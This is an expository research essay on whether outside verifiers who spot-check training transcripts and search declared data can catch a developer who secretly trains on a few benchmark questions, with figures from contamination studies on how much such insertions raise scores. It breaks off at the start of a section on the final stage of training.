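# Whether spot-checks of a training run can detect a few inserted benchmark items

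## How a verifier spot-checks a training run

Verifying training data means establishing, from outside, which texts a developer used to train a machine-learning model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that claims about training data mostly rest on trust and reputation. They propose that the developer hand over a record of the whole training run, and that an outside party test the record and re-run parts of it. Re-running all of it would cost too much, so the outside party makes spot-checks. It is hard for spot-checks to catch a developer who trained on everything in the record and also on a few public test questions that the record omits.

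A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Loss measures how far the predictions fall from the real text, so a lower loss on a passage means that the model predicts the passage better. Training consists of many small steps. In each training step the software takes a batch of texts, computes the direction in which moving the weights would raise the average loss on that batch fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, so that the loss falls. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, give the basic rule, which in words is:

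new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch

Spot-checks depend on this rule producing the same new weights from the same old weights and batch, up to small rounding differences, and different new weights if the batch is different.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. A segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints. For their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, giving 18 segments. Each step used a batch of 491,520 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a segment contains about 490 million tokens. A multiple-choice question of, say, 100 tokens would make up about one five-millionth of a segment.

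A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare their models. The well-known MMLU, for example, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) defines contamination as the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score beyond its real ability. Much of it happens by accident, when software that collects web pages also collects benchmark files or blog posts that discuss the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also lists deliberate contamination, in which developers train on benchmark items to climb a leaderboard. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even a small contaminated fraction of a trillion-token training set can spoil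 the results.

### What the trainer hands over

Choi and colleagues call their problem proof-of-training-data. A trainer (their "Prover") produces a model and makes a claim about the data it was trained on. A verifier checks that claim with far less computing power than the training run used.

The trainer gives the verifier a training transcript. It contains the training data, the code and settings needed to repeat the run (model design, optimizer, loss function, random seeds, possibly details of the hardware and software), and the series of checkpoints. The data are listed in the order they were used, because the verifier has to know which texts the trainer used between which checkpoints. This ordered list is the declared sequence, and any text the trainer used but left off the list is an undeclared item.

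Such lists exist for real runs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a training run of OLMo 2, an open language model, into which the researchers had inserted 12,414 copies of chosen documents. Using the index file that the training software saved, they found every copy at its planned position. All 93,632 rows of the file also matched the surviving logs of which data the machines had loaded. That is about as good as a declared sequence gets, but the same training software wrote both the file and the logs, and they would still match if other text had entered training by a route that neither covered.

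Choi and colleagues define a protocol as successful if the verifier accepts an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and rejects a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are both far below one half. The rejection guarantee must hold against any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. The definition uses probabilities because hardware adds noise to training and the verifier makes random choices. A transcript counts as false whenever the declared dataset D differs from the true dataset D*, which, read literally, includes leaving a single benchmark item out of D.

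Spot-checking assumes that a dishonest trainer is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, someone who will falsify the transcript only if they are likely to get away with it.

Nobody can yet prove that a protocol meets this definition for deep learning, and Choi and colleagues do not claim to. They list ways a trainer could cheat and show a defence against each. The trainer might invent, after training, a different dataset that would also have led to the final weights, or splice checkpoints from two separate runs into one transcript. The trainer might also declare data that never went into training (data subtraction) or train on extra data without declaring it (data addition). Inserting a few benchmark questions is data addition at about the smallest possible scale.

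The verifier could address all of these by repeating the whole run, but Choi and colleagues rule this out on cost, since a government that audited this way would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. A repeated run also wouldn't match the original exactly. Computers round numbers, and the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds the terms, so even an honest re-run on different hardware comes out slightly different, as Su, Yao and colleagues explain in *OVIG* (2026). No two full training runs end in exactly the same weights. However, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that a few steps from a known starting state, on known batches, do come out the same up to this rounding noise. This suggests replaying short segments instead, which means re-running each one on the declared data and comparing the resulting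 weights with the recorded ones.

### Where the idea came from

Jia and colleagues introduced replay for a different purpose, which was to let a trainer prove that it had done the work of training. Such a proof could help settle who owns a model after a theft, or help check hired machines that each do part of a job. In their scheme, called proof-of-learning, the trainer logs the weights at regular intervals, along with an index of the data used in between and signatures of that data. The verifier loads a logged checkpoint, repeats the logged steps, and accepts if the result is within a set tolerance of the next logged checkpoint.

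In each epoch (one pass through the data), Jia and colleagues have the verifier re-run the few intervals in which the weights moved furthest, rather than intervals chosen at random. They reason that honest updates tend to be small and that a forger who wants to save effort will leave large jumps somewhere.

Choi and colleagues kept proof-of-learning's use of checkpoints as evidence and its replay of training within a tolerance. They also kept two warning signs that take little compute to check: a sudden change in the loss on held-out text, and a segment in which the weights moved unusually far. But a proof-of-learning only has to defeat a cheat who uses less computing power than honest training would take, while a proof-of-training-data has to establish which data went in, however much computing power the trainer used. The trainer who inserts benchmark questions does all the honest training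 plus a little extra, so a check for skipped computation would not detect the insertion.

They also had to address published attacks. If the verifier has only enough compute to replay a tiny share of the segments, one such attack has the trainer falsify a modest fraction of the checkpoints, which will probably go undetected. In response, they added tests that need so little compute that the verifier can run them on every segment and replay only the segments that look wrong.

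### The combined protocol

Put together, the check runs as follows.

1. The verifier confirms that the last checkpoint in the transcript is the model in question.
2. The verifier runs the declared dataset through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and derives a random seed from the codes. The seed determines the order in which the trainer should have used the data. It also determines which texts the trainer should have held out of training for comparison.
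3. The same seed determines the starting weights. If the first checkpoint does not match them, the verifier rejects the transcript.
4. The verifier now goes through every segment with cheap tests. From the texts declared for the segment the verifier draws a small sample, 1% in the experiments, and computes the loss on each at the checkpoint before and the checkpoint after. Models briefly overfit to what they have just trained on, so these texts should stand out from held-out text and from texts declared for other segments. The verifier also looks for a jump in held-out loss and for a weight change out of line with the neighbouring segments. Segments that look suspicious go on a list.
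5. The verifier adds some segments drawn at random.
6. The verifier replays every segment on the list. If the recomputed weights fall outside the tolerance, that is strong evidence of a false transcript, and the verifier can repeat the replay several times to see how much honest repetitions vary among themselves.

A transcript that survives all this is accepted as true.

If the texts sampled in step 4 fit the checkpoint no better than texts drawn from the whole training set, the verifier repeats the test with a larger sample. If the result is the same, the verifier investigates further or rejects the transcript.

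Choi and colleagues include random segments in step 5 so that the verifier can learn from a few honest replays what a normal weight change looks like. Without that baseline, if a trainer had added data to every segment, all the weight changes would be larger together and none would stand out. They don't specify how many random segments to draw. Step 5 also matters when a trainer adds only a few benchmark questions, because unless the tests that need little compute flag the segment containing them, only the random draw can put that segment on the list.

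More recent designs use a random draw that takes place after the trainer has committed to its work, so the trainer cannot know in advance which segments to keep clean. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer commits each epoch's checkpoints to a tamper-evident ledger before anyone generates the random numbers that pick the segments for replay. Su and colleagues have the trainer commit the whole run before the draw.

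Spot-checking requires the trainer to disclose data, code and weights to a verifier who will keep them secure. The verifier, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, also needs hardware that can reproduce segments of the original run, though not necessarily bit for bit.

### What the hashed seed prevents

The seed in steps 2 and 3 is there to stop a trainer from making up a dataset afterwards. Choi and colleagues construct it like this:

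seed = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the texts in the dataset, H is a public hash function, and ∘ joins codes end to end. The trainer chooses r, a 32-bit number, so they can run several experiments on the same data. Two public generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the data order.

Without such a rule, a trainer has two known ways to fake a history for a finished model. One is to pick "random" starting weights that lie close to the final ones. The other is to craft or reorder batches so that each gradient pushes the weights towards the desired end point, which requires knowing the current weights while choosing the data. The seed makes this impossible because the trainer must fix all the data before the first weights exist. Changing a single bit of the data produces a new seed, and with it new starting weights and an unrelated order. A trainer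 who wants two datasets with similar orders can only guess and check, which is infeasible for datasets of any substantial size.

Suppose a trainer mixes 50 benchmark questions into the dataset, computes the seed from the mixture, trains, and then deletes the 50 questions from the declaration. The hashes of the remaining data give a different seed, so the starting weights do not match and the verifier rejects the run at step 3.

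Now suppose the trainer chooses the clean dataset first and computes the seed from it. The trainer then starts from the prescribed weights and follows the prescribed order, but adds the 50 questions to a few of the batches. The starting weights match, and the trainer did use the declared texts in the declared order. The seed doesn't depend on the 50 questions, because the trainer never hashed them.

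The seed commits the trainer to having used the declared dataset, but the trainer could also have used other data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a trainer can still take two datasets and train on both, interleaving the batches. The preprint of the paper adds that undisclosed data can go into existing batches or into new ones placed between them. Choi and colleagues class this as data addition and leave it to the other defences.

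The method also requires the data to exist before training begins, or at least to arrive in large blocks that the trainer can hash one at a time. This excludes reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data as it goes. The test of data order can show only whether a text belongs to its assigned segment, not the step at which it was used.

### Two samples that are easy to confuse

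Choi and colleagues report that their new tests take 1.3% as much compute as training. This figure covers the tests in step 4 but not any replay.

For each sampled text, the verifier computes the loss at the checkpoints before and after the segment. It also computes the loss once on each of an equal number of held-out texts, and once on each of an equal number of texts from elsewhere in training. That makes four loss computations per sampled text. Each takes about a third of the compute needed to train on the same text, and the sample is 1% of the data, so the spot-check takes 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or about 1.3%, of the training compute.

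A verifier who replays a segment must redo all the training in it, so replaying 2 segments out of 100 takes 2% of the run's compute. The fraction of the whole run that the verifier replays is the replay share, written p. The GPT-2 experiment has 18 segments, so replaying one takes 1/18 of the run's compute, or 5.6%. By this arithmetic, replaying one segment takes about four times as much compute as running the low-compute tests on all 18.

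The difference in what each sample can cover matters more than the difference in compute. The verifier draws the 1% sample from the declared texts in every segment, so the sample cannot include an undeclared question. Even testing 100% of the declared texts would miss that question, because the verifier cannot compute the loss on a text that nobody has handed over or thought to test.

The verifier replays only some of the segments, but in those it re-runs everything the trainer declared. If the trainer used anything else in a replayed segment, the recorded weights should differ from the recomputed ones, though perhaps not by enough to notice. A verifier's report that it tested every segment of a run, using 1.3% of the run's compute, is therefore not yet evidence about undeclared items, for which the relevant number is p.

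### The stated limit

Choi and colleagues write that their protocol does not address small-scale data additions, and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on cue). Their defences would not detect a trainer who adds a modest amount of data within a small number of segments. In an appendix, they list checking whether a model trained on one particular data point as a goal a verifier might have, but they leave this problem unsolved. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, identify the same weakness in statistical tests of this family: a transcript can show all the expected signs of overfitting to the declared data even when the trainer has also used other data.

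Choi and colleagues rule out repeating the whole training run and say that any usable protocol must use much less compute than training did. They concede that this makes it "near certain that the Verifier will fail to catch" a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points. They instead aim to catch transcripts that are wrong about a substantial fraction of the data.

That is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which requires the verifier to reject any false dataset with high probability, however small the difference. It also helps a covert adversary, who lies when the risk of being caught is low. But the claim comes without a calculation. The probability of a miss depends on how many questions the trainer needs to insert, how many segments contain them, how large p is, and what the verifier sees when it replays one of those segments.

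## Test items inside the declared data and test items missing from it

A benchmark question can get into a model by four routes, and the check that might find it depends on the route.

1. The question stands in the declared sequence. The trainer used it and listed it.
2. The trainer used everything in the declared sequence and also the question.
3. The trainer took a declared text out of its batch and put the question in its place.
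4. The trainer used the question before the first checkpoint in the transcript, or after the last one.

If a test item is in the declared data, the transcript is accurate and every segment replays correctly, because the trainer did train on that data. The trainer's only false statement is the separate claim that the model never saw the benchmark. Replay can't expose that claim as false, but the verifier has the whole declared sequence and can search it for test items.

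A swap makes the declared list false in two ways, since it names a text that the trainer never used and omits one that they did. Choi and colleagues note that adding a lot of data to a segment makes the weights move unusually far, and that a trainer can keep the total right and hide the jump by removing as much data as they added. A handful of questions causes hardly any jump, so the trainer has little reason to swap. Swapping also exposes the trainer, at least in principle, to tests for data subtraction.

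Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, borrow the terms precision and recall from information retrieval. Precision means that the trainer really used the disclosed data, and recall means that the trainer used no other data. They consider recall very difficult to verify for anyone who doesn't know which texts to test for. A public benchmark is easier to test for, because the verifier has the questions.

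### Searching the declared sequence

Searching text for exact copies takes little enough computation that a verifier can cover the entire declared sequence, so the replay share p doesn't affect this search. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) indexed FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages with 1.4 trillion tokens. The index took 53.8 hours to build and fills 21.6 terabytes of disk. With it, 95% of exact look-ups took 0.34 milliseconds or less. At that speed, looking up 50 phrases from each of 10,000 test questions (500,000 look-ups, one after another) would take about three minutes. A verifier without an index can find exact copies in a single pass with rolling hashes, short codes that software updates as it moves along the text.

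Searching for test items requires the trainer to hand over the texts themselves. To protect confidential data, Choi and colleagues suggest the trainer might disclose only hashes and supply the full data inside a secure computing cluster. A document's hash matches only an identical document, so the search would have to run inside the cluster.

Most searches compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, the invented test question "Which gas makes up most of the air on Earth?" has ten words and therefore six 5-grams, from "which gas makes up most" to "of the air on Earth". A forum post that copies the question shares all six. The encyclopedia sentence "Nitrogen makes up most of the air on Earth" isn't a test question but still shares four. A paraphrase of the question, such as "What is the main component of our planet's atmosphere?", shares none.

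*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a text as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any text in the dataset. The developers of Llama 3 looked for shared runs of 8 tokens, and those of GPT-4 for shared runs of 50 characters. To test such rules, Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models completed exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some passages had near-copies left in the data, some overlapped with shorter fragments, and some were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. Stricter filters, which also removed partial overlaps, reduced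 the figure to about 1%, but no single value of n was sufficient.

An exact search misses copies with small formatting changes. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted copies of sentences from novels in two open training corpora, and notes that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to make the search miss a copy. A verifier should therefore strip out formatting first, search for fairly short n-grams, and read the matches, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check.

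Such searches have found test items in training data. Yoneda and colleagues flagged a question if at least 80% of its ten-token runs occurred in the corpus, and exact matching alone flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open language model. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared there word for word. The Olmo team had run standard decontamination software and published its data, and has since fixed the error. Replaying Olmo 3's training would not have revealed the contamination.

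### Rewordings, translations and near-duplicates

Yang and colleagues made the weakness of n-gram matching widely known in 2023 with a study of rephrased test questions. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, that study and two later ones established that training corpora contain reworded test questions and that training on them raises scores on the originals. Yang and colleagues also found that standard filters missed the reworded questions. Their models had at most 13 billion weights, and they searched 23 gigabytes of text.

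Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes and used a broader definition. They counted a training text as a semantic duplicate if it shares the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar content, and then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found semantic duplicates of 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and of 100% of those in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best single standard filter removed 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces. All the filters together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

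The duplicates behind the 100% are mostly real, although the judge made errors. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates on which the researchers checked it. With 100 candidates for each test item, independent errors at that rate would produce at least one false match for more than 99% of items. But Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, and the judge accepted about 40% of the closest MBPP matches, far more than a 5.5% error rate could explain. Even a real duplicate may not have been inserted. One is another programmer's function for flattening a nested list, which is also an MBPP exercise. Any large collection of Python code will contain such a function.

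Searching by meaning also takes much more compute than searching by wording. Spiesberger and colleagues could embed only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, along with all the data from later stages, using an embedding model with 8 billion weights. Suppose that running a text through a model takes a third as much compute as training the same model on it, and that compute grows in proportion to the number of weights. Embedding a full dataset would then take about 38% as much compute as training a 7-billion-weight model on it, which is too much for a verifier who is supposed to use far less than the trainer. For a model with 700 billion weights, it would take less than 0.5%.

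The soft search of Yoneda and colleagues allows for inserted, deleted and similar words, and typically takes a fraction of a second. It flagged 36 questions that exact matching had missed. The researchers read these and judged 29 to be real matches, of which 18 differed from the test question only in small details such as a comma and 11 were the same problem with different numbers. The method compares words one at a time, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States" or a question with its French translation. The verifier could translate the benchmark and search again, but would have to guess the wording of the inserted translation.

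A dishonest trainer can therefore reword the test questions and declare the reworded versions, rather than hide the originals. The transcript is then true, every replay succeeds, and an n-gram search finds nothing. This may well be the safer way to cheat for a trainer who expects replay.

### What counts as a test item

A web page that quotes one question is the easy case. For example, one MMLU question asks how charges flow in direct current, and Yoneda and colleagues found a page with nearly the same sentence, completed with the answer, "in one direction". The verifier can report this as a copy without alleging cheating, because the page may be an ordinary study aid and whoever wrote the question may have taken it from a similar source.

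It is less clear whether a textbook problem counts as a test item when only the numbers differ. A question in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, gives two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11 and asks for the larger. Yoneda and colleagues found the same problem on the web with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution. The longest run of words the two share is six, so a rule that requires eight would miss the match. The answers are 18 and 79, so memorizing one doesn't help with the other, but learning the method does. The web problem is a duplicate under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition but not under any verbatim one.

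The declared data may also contain synthetic problems that a language model wrote after being shown a test item. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how much such problems still have in common with the originals. They trained ten models on the original questions of five benchmarks, then tested them on versions rewritten in 20 ways, including synonyms, translation and entirely new questions that imitated the old ones. None of the 20 methods was significantly better on all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged at removing the advantage of having trained on the originals. Success on all five is a demanding standard, and the experiment tested whether training on originals helps with rewrites, not whether training on rewrites helps with originals. Still, it would be surprising if training helped in only one direction.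 A declared sequence shows the synthetic problem but not how the trainer obtained it, so the verifier would have to ask for the prompts that produced it.

We also can't count a text as a test item just because training on it raises the score. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about invented events. The models became better at answering questions about those events without having seen the questions, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

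*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* puts the difficulty briefly: even with full access to a dataset, whether a document is "in" it depends on the document's length and uniqueness, because "overlap itself is a fuzzy concept". Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this by making the choice explicit. They fix a passage length ℓ, a measure d of how much two passages differ, and a tolerance ε. Then

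membership(s) = 1 if the dataset contains some passage y of length ℓ with d(y, s) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

With ε = 0, only verbatim copies count. With a larger ε, near-duplicates count too, and Cooper and colleagues regard these as members for practical purposes because the model was trained on their content. A verifier and a trainer could agree on ℓ, d and ε before the search. The boundary would still be arbitrary, but neither side could move it after seeing the results.

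Near-duplicates in the declared data can make an honest trainer appear to have trained on undeclared test items. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on news articles and then used membership inference, which judges from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. The test was set to give 1% false alarms on articles with no near-duplicate in the training data. When a near-duplicate was present but the article itself was not, the test wrongly reported the article as present 99.70% of the time. Paraphrases had far less effect, raising false alarms to 10% in a test set for 5%. On a second set of texts, the test could again tell almost perfectly whether the exact text was present after it was recalibrated on models that had also seen the near-duplicates. A verifier who holds the declared sequence can look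 up the near-duplicates, though recalibration requires training many comparison models. It makes sense to search the declared data before interpreting the model's behaviour on a test question.

### From the first weights to the released ones

Searching the data and replaying the training can't detect test questions that the trainer used outside the period the transcript covers. If the model starts from random weights, the hashed seed rules out training before that period. If the trainer started from somebody else's model, the transcript has to include that model's history too, or the verifier has to accept that the model may already have been trained on the questions.

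The end of training is easier to overlook, because developers rarely release the weights exactly as pretraining leaves them. The public index that Nik Khah used for OLMo 2 covers the main pretraining data but not a short final stage, called annealing, on a separate mix of texts. Nobody hid that stage, but a search of the index cannot find a test question that entered there. Instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning typically come later still, and the ZebraLogic puzzles were in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. A complete transcript therefore covers every stage up to the weights that users get. The verifier should check that the last checkpoint and the released weights are identical, not just close, since Choi and colleagues concede that their protocol cannot detect small modifications to the weights.

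Their protocol does not extend to reinforcement learning, so for a model like Olmo 3 it could at best verify the earlier training stages. However, the problems given to the model during reinforcement learning often exist in advance, and the verifier can search them for test items, as Spiesberger and colleagues did.

Suppose the transcript covers everything from the starting weights to the released ones, and the verifier has searched all the texts it lists. Any remaining test items are ones the trainer used without declaring them, either in addition to the declared texts or in place of some of them. For these items, the verifier doesn't have to decide how closely a text must resemble a test question, because leaving out any text makes the transcript false. But the verifier has no text to search, and the only traces of the missing items are in the weights.

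## How much a few test items can raise a benchmark score

A trainer who trains on test questions but leaves them out of the declared sequence risks getting caught in exchange for a higher benchmark score. If a few questions hardly raise the score, missing them matters little to a verifier. The effect depends heavily on whether "a few" means a small share of the training tokens, a small number of distinct questions, or a small number of copies of each question.

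The share of the training data that test items take up can differ enormously from the share of the benchmark they cover. If each question takes 50 tokens, one copy each of 10,000 questions comes to 500,000 tokens, which is a negligible share of a modern training run but may cover an entire benchmark. At the same length, five questions repeated 144 times each come to only 36,000 tokens. The model may well memorize those five questions, but the test may have thousands.

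### Copies scattered through pretraining

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the effect of repeating test questions in training data. They trained language models with 124 million to 1.6 billion weights from scratch on educational web pages. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, each with its correct answer, at random positions in the data. These included MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short scene. Different sets of questions appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and the researchers kept 10,000 questions out of training. The model's answer to a question is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. The effect of contamination is the accuracy on inserted questions minus the accuracy on held-out ones.

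That subtraction is only fair if training on one question doesn't help with another, and benchmarks contain many near-duplicates. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, has two questions about how to close a cabinet. Bordt and colleagues therefore filtered out similar questions, then checked that the filter had worked. A model that scored over 97% on its inserted questions scored 42.2% on the held-out ones, while a model with no inserted questions scored 41.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

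The table gives the accuracy of four models, each trained on about 20 tokens per weight. A 2022 study recommended this ratio as the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Researchers call this much training data one Chinchilla, after the model in that study.

| Weights in the model | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22% | 48.14% | 56.92% | 96.45% |
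| 350 million | 44.72% | 55.69% | 69.90% | 95.50% |
| 774 million | 49.16% | 64.76% | 81.30% | 96.05% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06% | 67.61% | 82.32% | 95.40% |

Four copies raised the largest model's accuracy on those questions by more than 15 points. The evidence for a single copy is weaker. Bordt and colleagues infer from the 774-million-parameter model's 15-point gap that one copy could add as much as 3 points. In their preliminary trials, one copy often added one or two points, about as much as the margin of error. Inserting 10,000 questions once takes about 0.5 million of the 774-million-parameter model's 15.5 billion training tokens, or 0.003%.

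At least in models of this size, test questions that make up 0.003% of the training tokens can raise a score by up to 3 points. But that 0.003% contains 10,000 questions, and the gain is an average over all of them. If the trainer inserts one copy each of five questions from a 10,000-question test, an average gain of 3 points on those five adds 0.0015 points to the overall score.

A larger suite of models also shows an effect from one copy. According to *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), researchers trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights on up to 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair also trained on items from five benchmarks, with each item randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. *Hubble* (2025), the paper that introduced the suite, reports that a single copy raised accuracy on three of the five benchmarks in models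 trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on items with zero copies stayed about the same, apart from small gains on one benchmark and under some settings of another.

The gain also depends on the test using the same format as the inserted text. When *Hubble* inserted items in multiple-choice format and tested them as fill-in-the-blank, more copies led to lower accuracy.

### How further training removes the gain

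The gain in score depends on the size of the model and the amount of other training data, as well as on the number of copies of each test item. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Training on more data reduced the gain. For the 124-million-weight model, twelve copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, but at fifteen times that amount the researchers could no longer distinguish the gain from zero.

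To see why, the researchers inserted all the questions during the second Chinchilla of a longer run. The loss on these questions dropped sharply while the model was training on them, then drifted back towards the loss on held-out questions. One Chinchilla later, even questions with four copies showed an accuracy gain. After five Chinchillas of clean data, the gain was gone, even for questions with 144 copies. Clean data only had this effect if it was new. When the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, its advantage in loss on the inserted questions shrank and then levelled off above zero.

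The gain also depends on when the model sees the copies. Questions seen mostly early in training gained the least. Surprisingly, questions whose copies were spread evenly through the run gained the most, more than those with copies concentrated near the end. A trainer who knows this has little reason to insert the copies mostly early, which affects which segments a verifier should replay.

Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo. They took a partly trained checkpoint with 7 billion weights and trained it on every question from four benchmarks, four times each, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. They then continued ordinary training for 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining run, after which 87% of the gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. On two of the benchmarks, the scores were no longer significantly higher than scores without contamination.

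In a version of OLMo with about 1 billion weights, 96% of a 15-point gain disappeared within 1% of the remaining training. The larger model, with 5.9 times as many weights, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to lose the same amount. Two model sizes can't establish a rule, but if the tokens needed kept growing in proportion to the weights, the largest models would need far more clean data than OLMo did to lose a gain.

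Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AdamW, the optimizer these models use, each step multiplies the existing weights by (1 − γλ), where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting, and then adds the new update. An update made at step t₁ therefore survives to step t₂ multiplied by

w = (1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × …, with one factor for each step in between.

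For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of what remains of an earlier update, so about 5% of the update survives 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found in their experiments that models forgot questions faster than this surviving share shrank. Assuming the same is true of bigger runs, they calculate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its run, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. They extrapolated these figures from the training settings, one of which they had to assume for Llama 3, and nobody inserted questions into those runs to check.

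A replication supports the main result. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, or about seven Chinchillas, with benchmark questions spread evenly through the data. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19. In the table above, the corresponding gains for a model of similar size at one Chinchilla are about 16 and 43 points. The two models differ in design and training data, so the extra data may not account for the whole difference. The replication also shared its training run with nine other experiments, but the researchers tested for interactions between the experiments and found them negligible.

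Developers now routinely train on well over the Chinchilla amount of data. Llama 3 70B, for instance, reportedly used 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times that amount. A few copies of a test item that leaked into such a run by accident may therefore add almost nothing to the score. Some evidence against this comes from Llama 3's developers, who compared test questions that overlap with the training data and questions that don't. They estimated gains of up to 14 points on HellaSwag and 8 on PIQA. But the overlapping questions might be easier for other reasons, and a question on the open web can appear in the training data many times rather than a few. Bordt and colleagues caution that further experiments are needed to confirm their results in models with more than 7 billion weights.

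### Tests that require a written solution

The seven benchmarks that Bordt and colleagues used are all multiple choice. A small shift in the probabilities can change which answer ranks highest, so it isn't surprising that four copies raise the score. Many newer benchmarks require the model to write out a solution instead.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this case with MATH, whose test set has 5,000 problems with full solutions. They trained separate models of 34 million to 344 million weights on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the entire test set. Scores stayed close to the uncontaminated baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100.

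One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens. The largest model trained on 20 tokens per weight, or about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its data. This is not a small insertion, whether measured in tokens, questions or repetitions.

However, even a single copy of the test set in the training data lowered the loss on the test solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the uncontaminated models to estimate the lowest loss that clean training could reach with unlimited compute. Almost all the models trained with one copy of the test set had a loss below that estimate. The estimate is extrapolated from five small models, so its exact value is uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that their finding may conflict with earlier claims that models do not memorize a text word for word after seeing it once.

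Loss can fall without any improvement in the score because the model has to get many tokens in a row right to reproduce a memorized solution. Suppose that at each token the model has a 98% chance of continuing the solution correctly, independently of the other tokens. It then completes a 200-token solution correctly about 2% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). A single copy may thus leave a trace that a verifier could look for without raising the score. Shorter solutions are easier to reproduce in full, so a trainer might do better by inserting each problem followed immediately by its final answer, a variant that Schaeffer and colleagues did not test.

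The gains in this experiment were also fragile. When the researchers changed the wording of the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the scores of even models trained on hundreds of copies fell back to almost zero. Sampling more randomly from heavily contaminated models' predictions cut their scores by a factor of up to 40. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, as Bordt and colleagues also found.

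These models are tiny by current standards and can barely do mathematics, so they could rely on little besides memory. Larger models seem to benefit more from the test items in their training data. In the 2023 study by Yang and colleagues, a model with 13 billion weights gained over 20 points after training on rephrased test questions. It therefore seems safer to conclude from Schaeffer and colleagues' results that a score based on written solutions can lag far behind improvements in the loss than that a frontier model needs 100 copies.

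### Test items in the final stage of training

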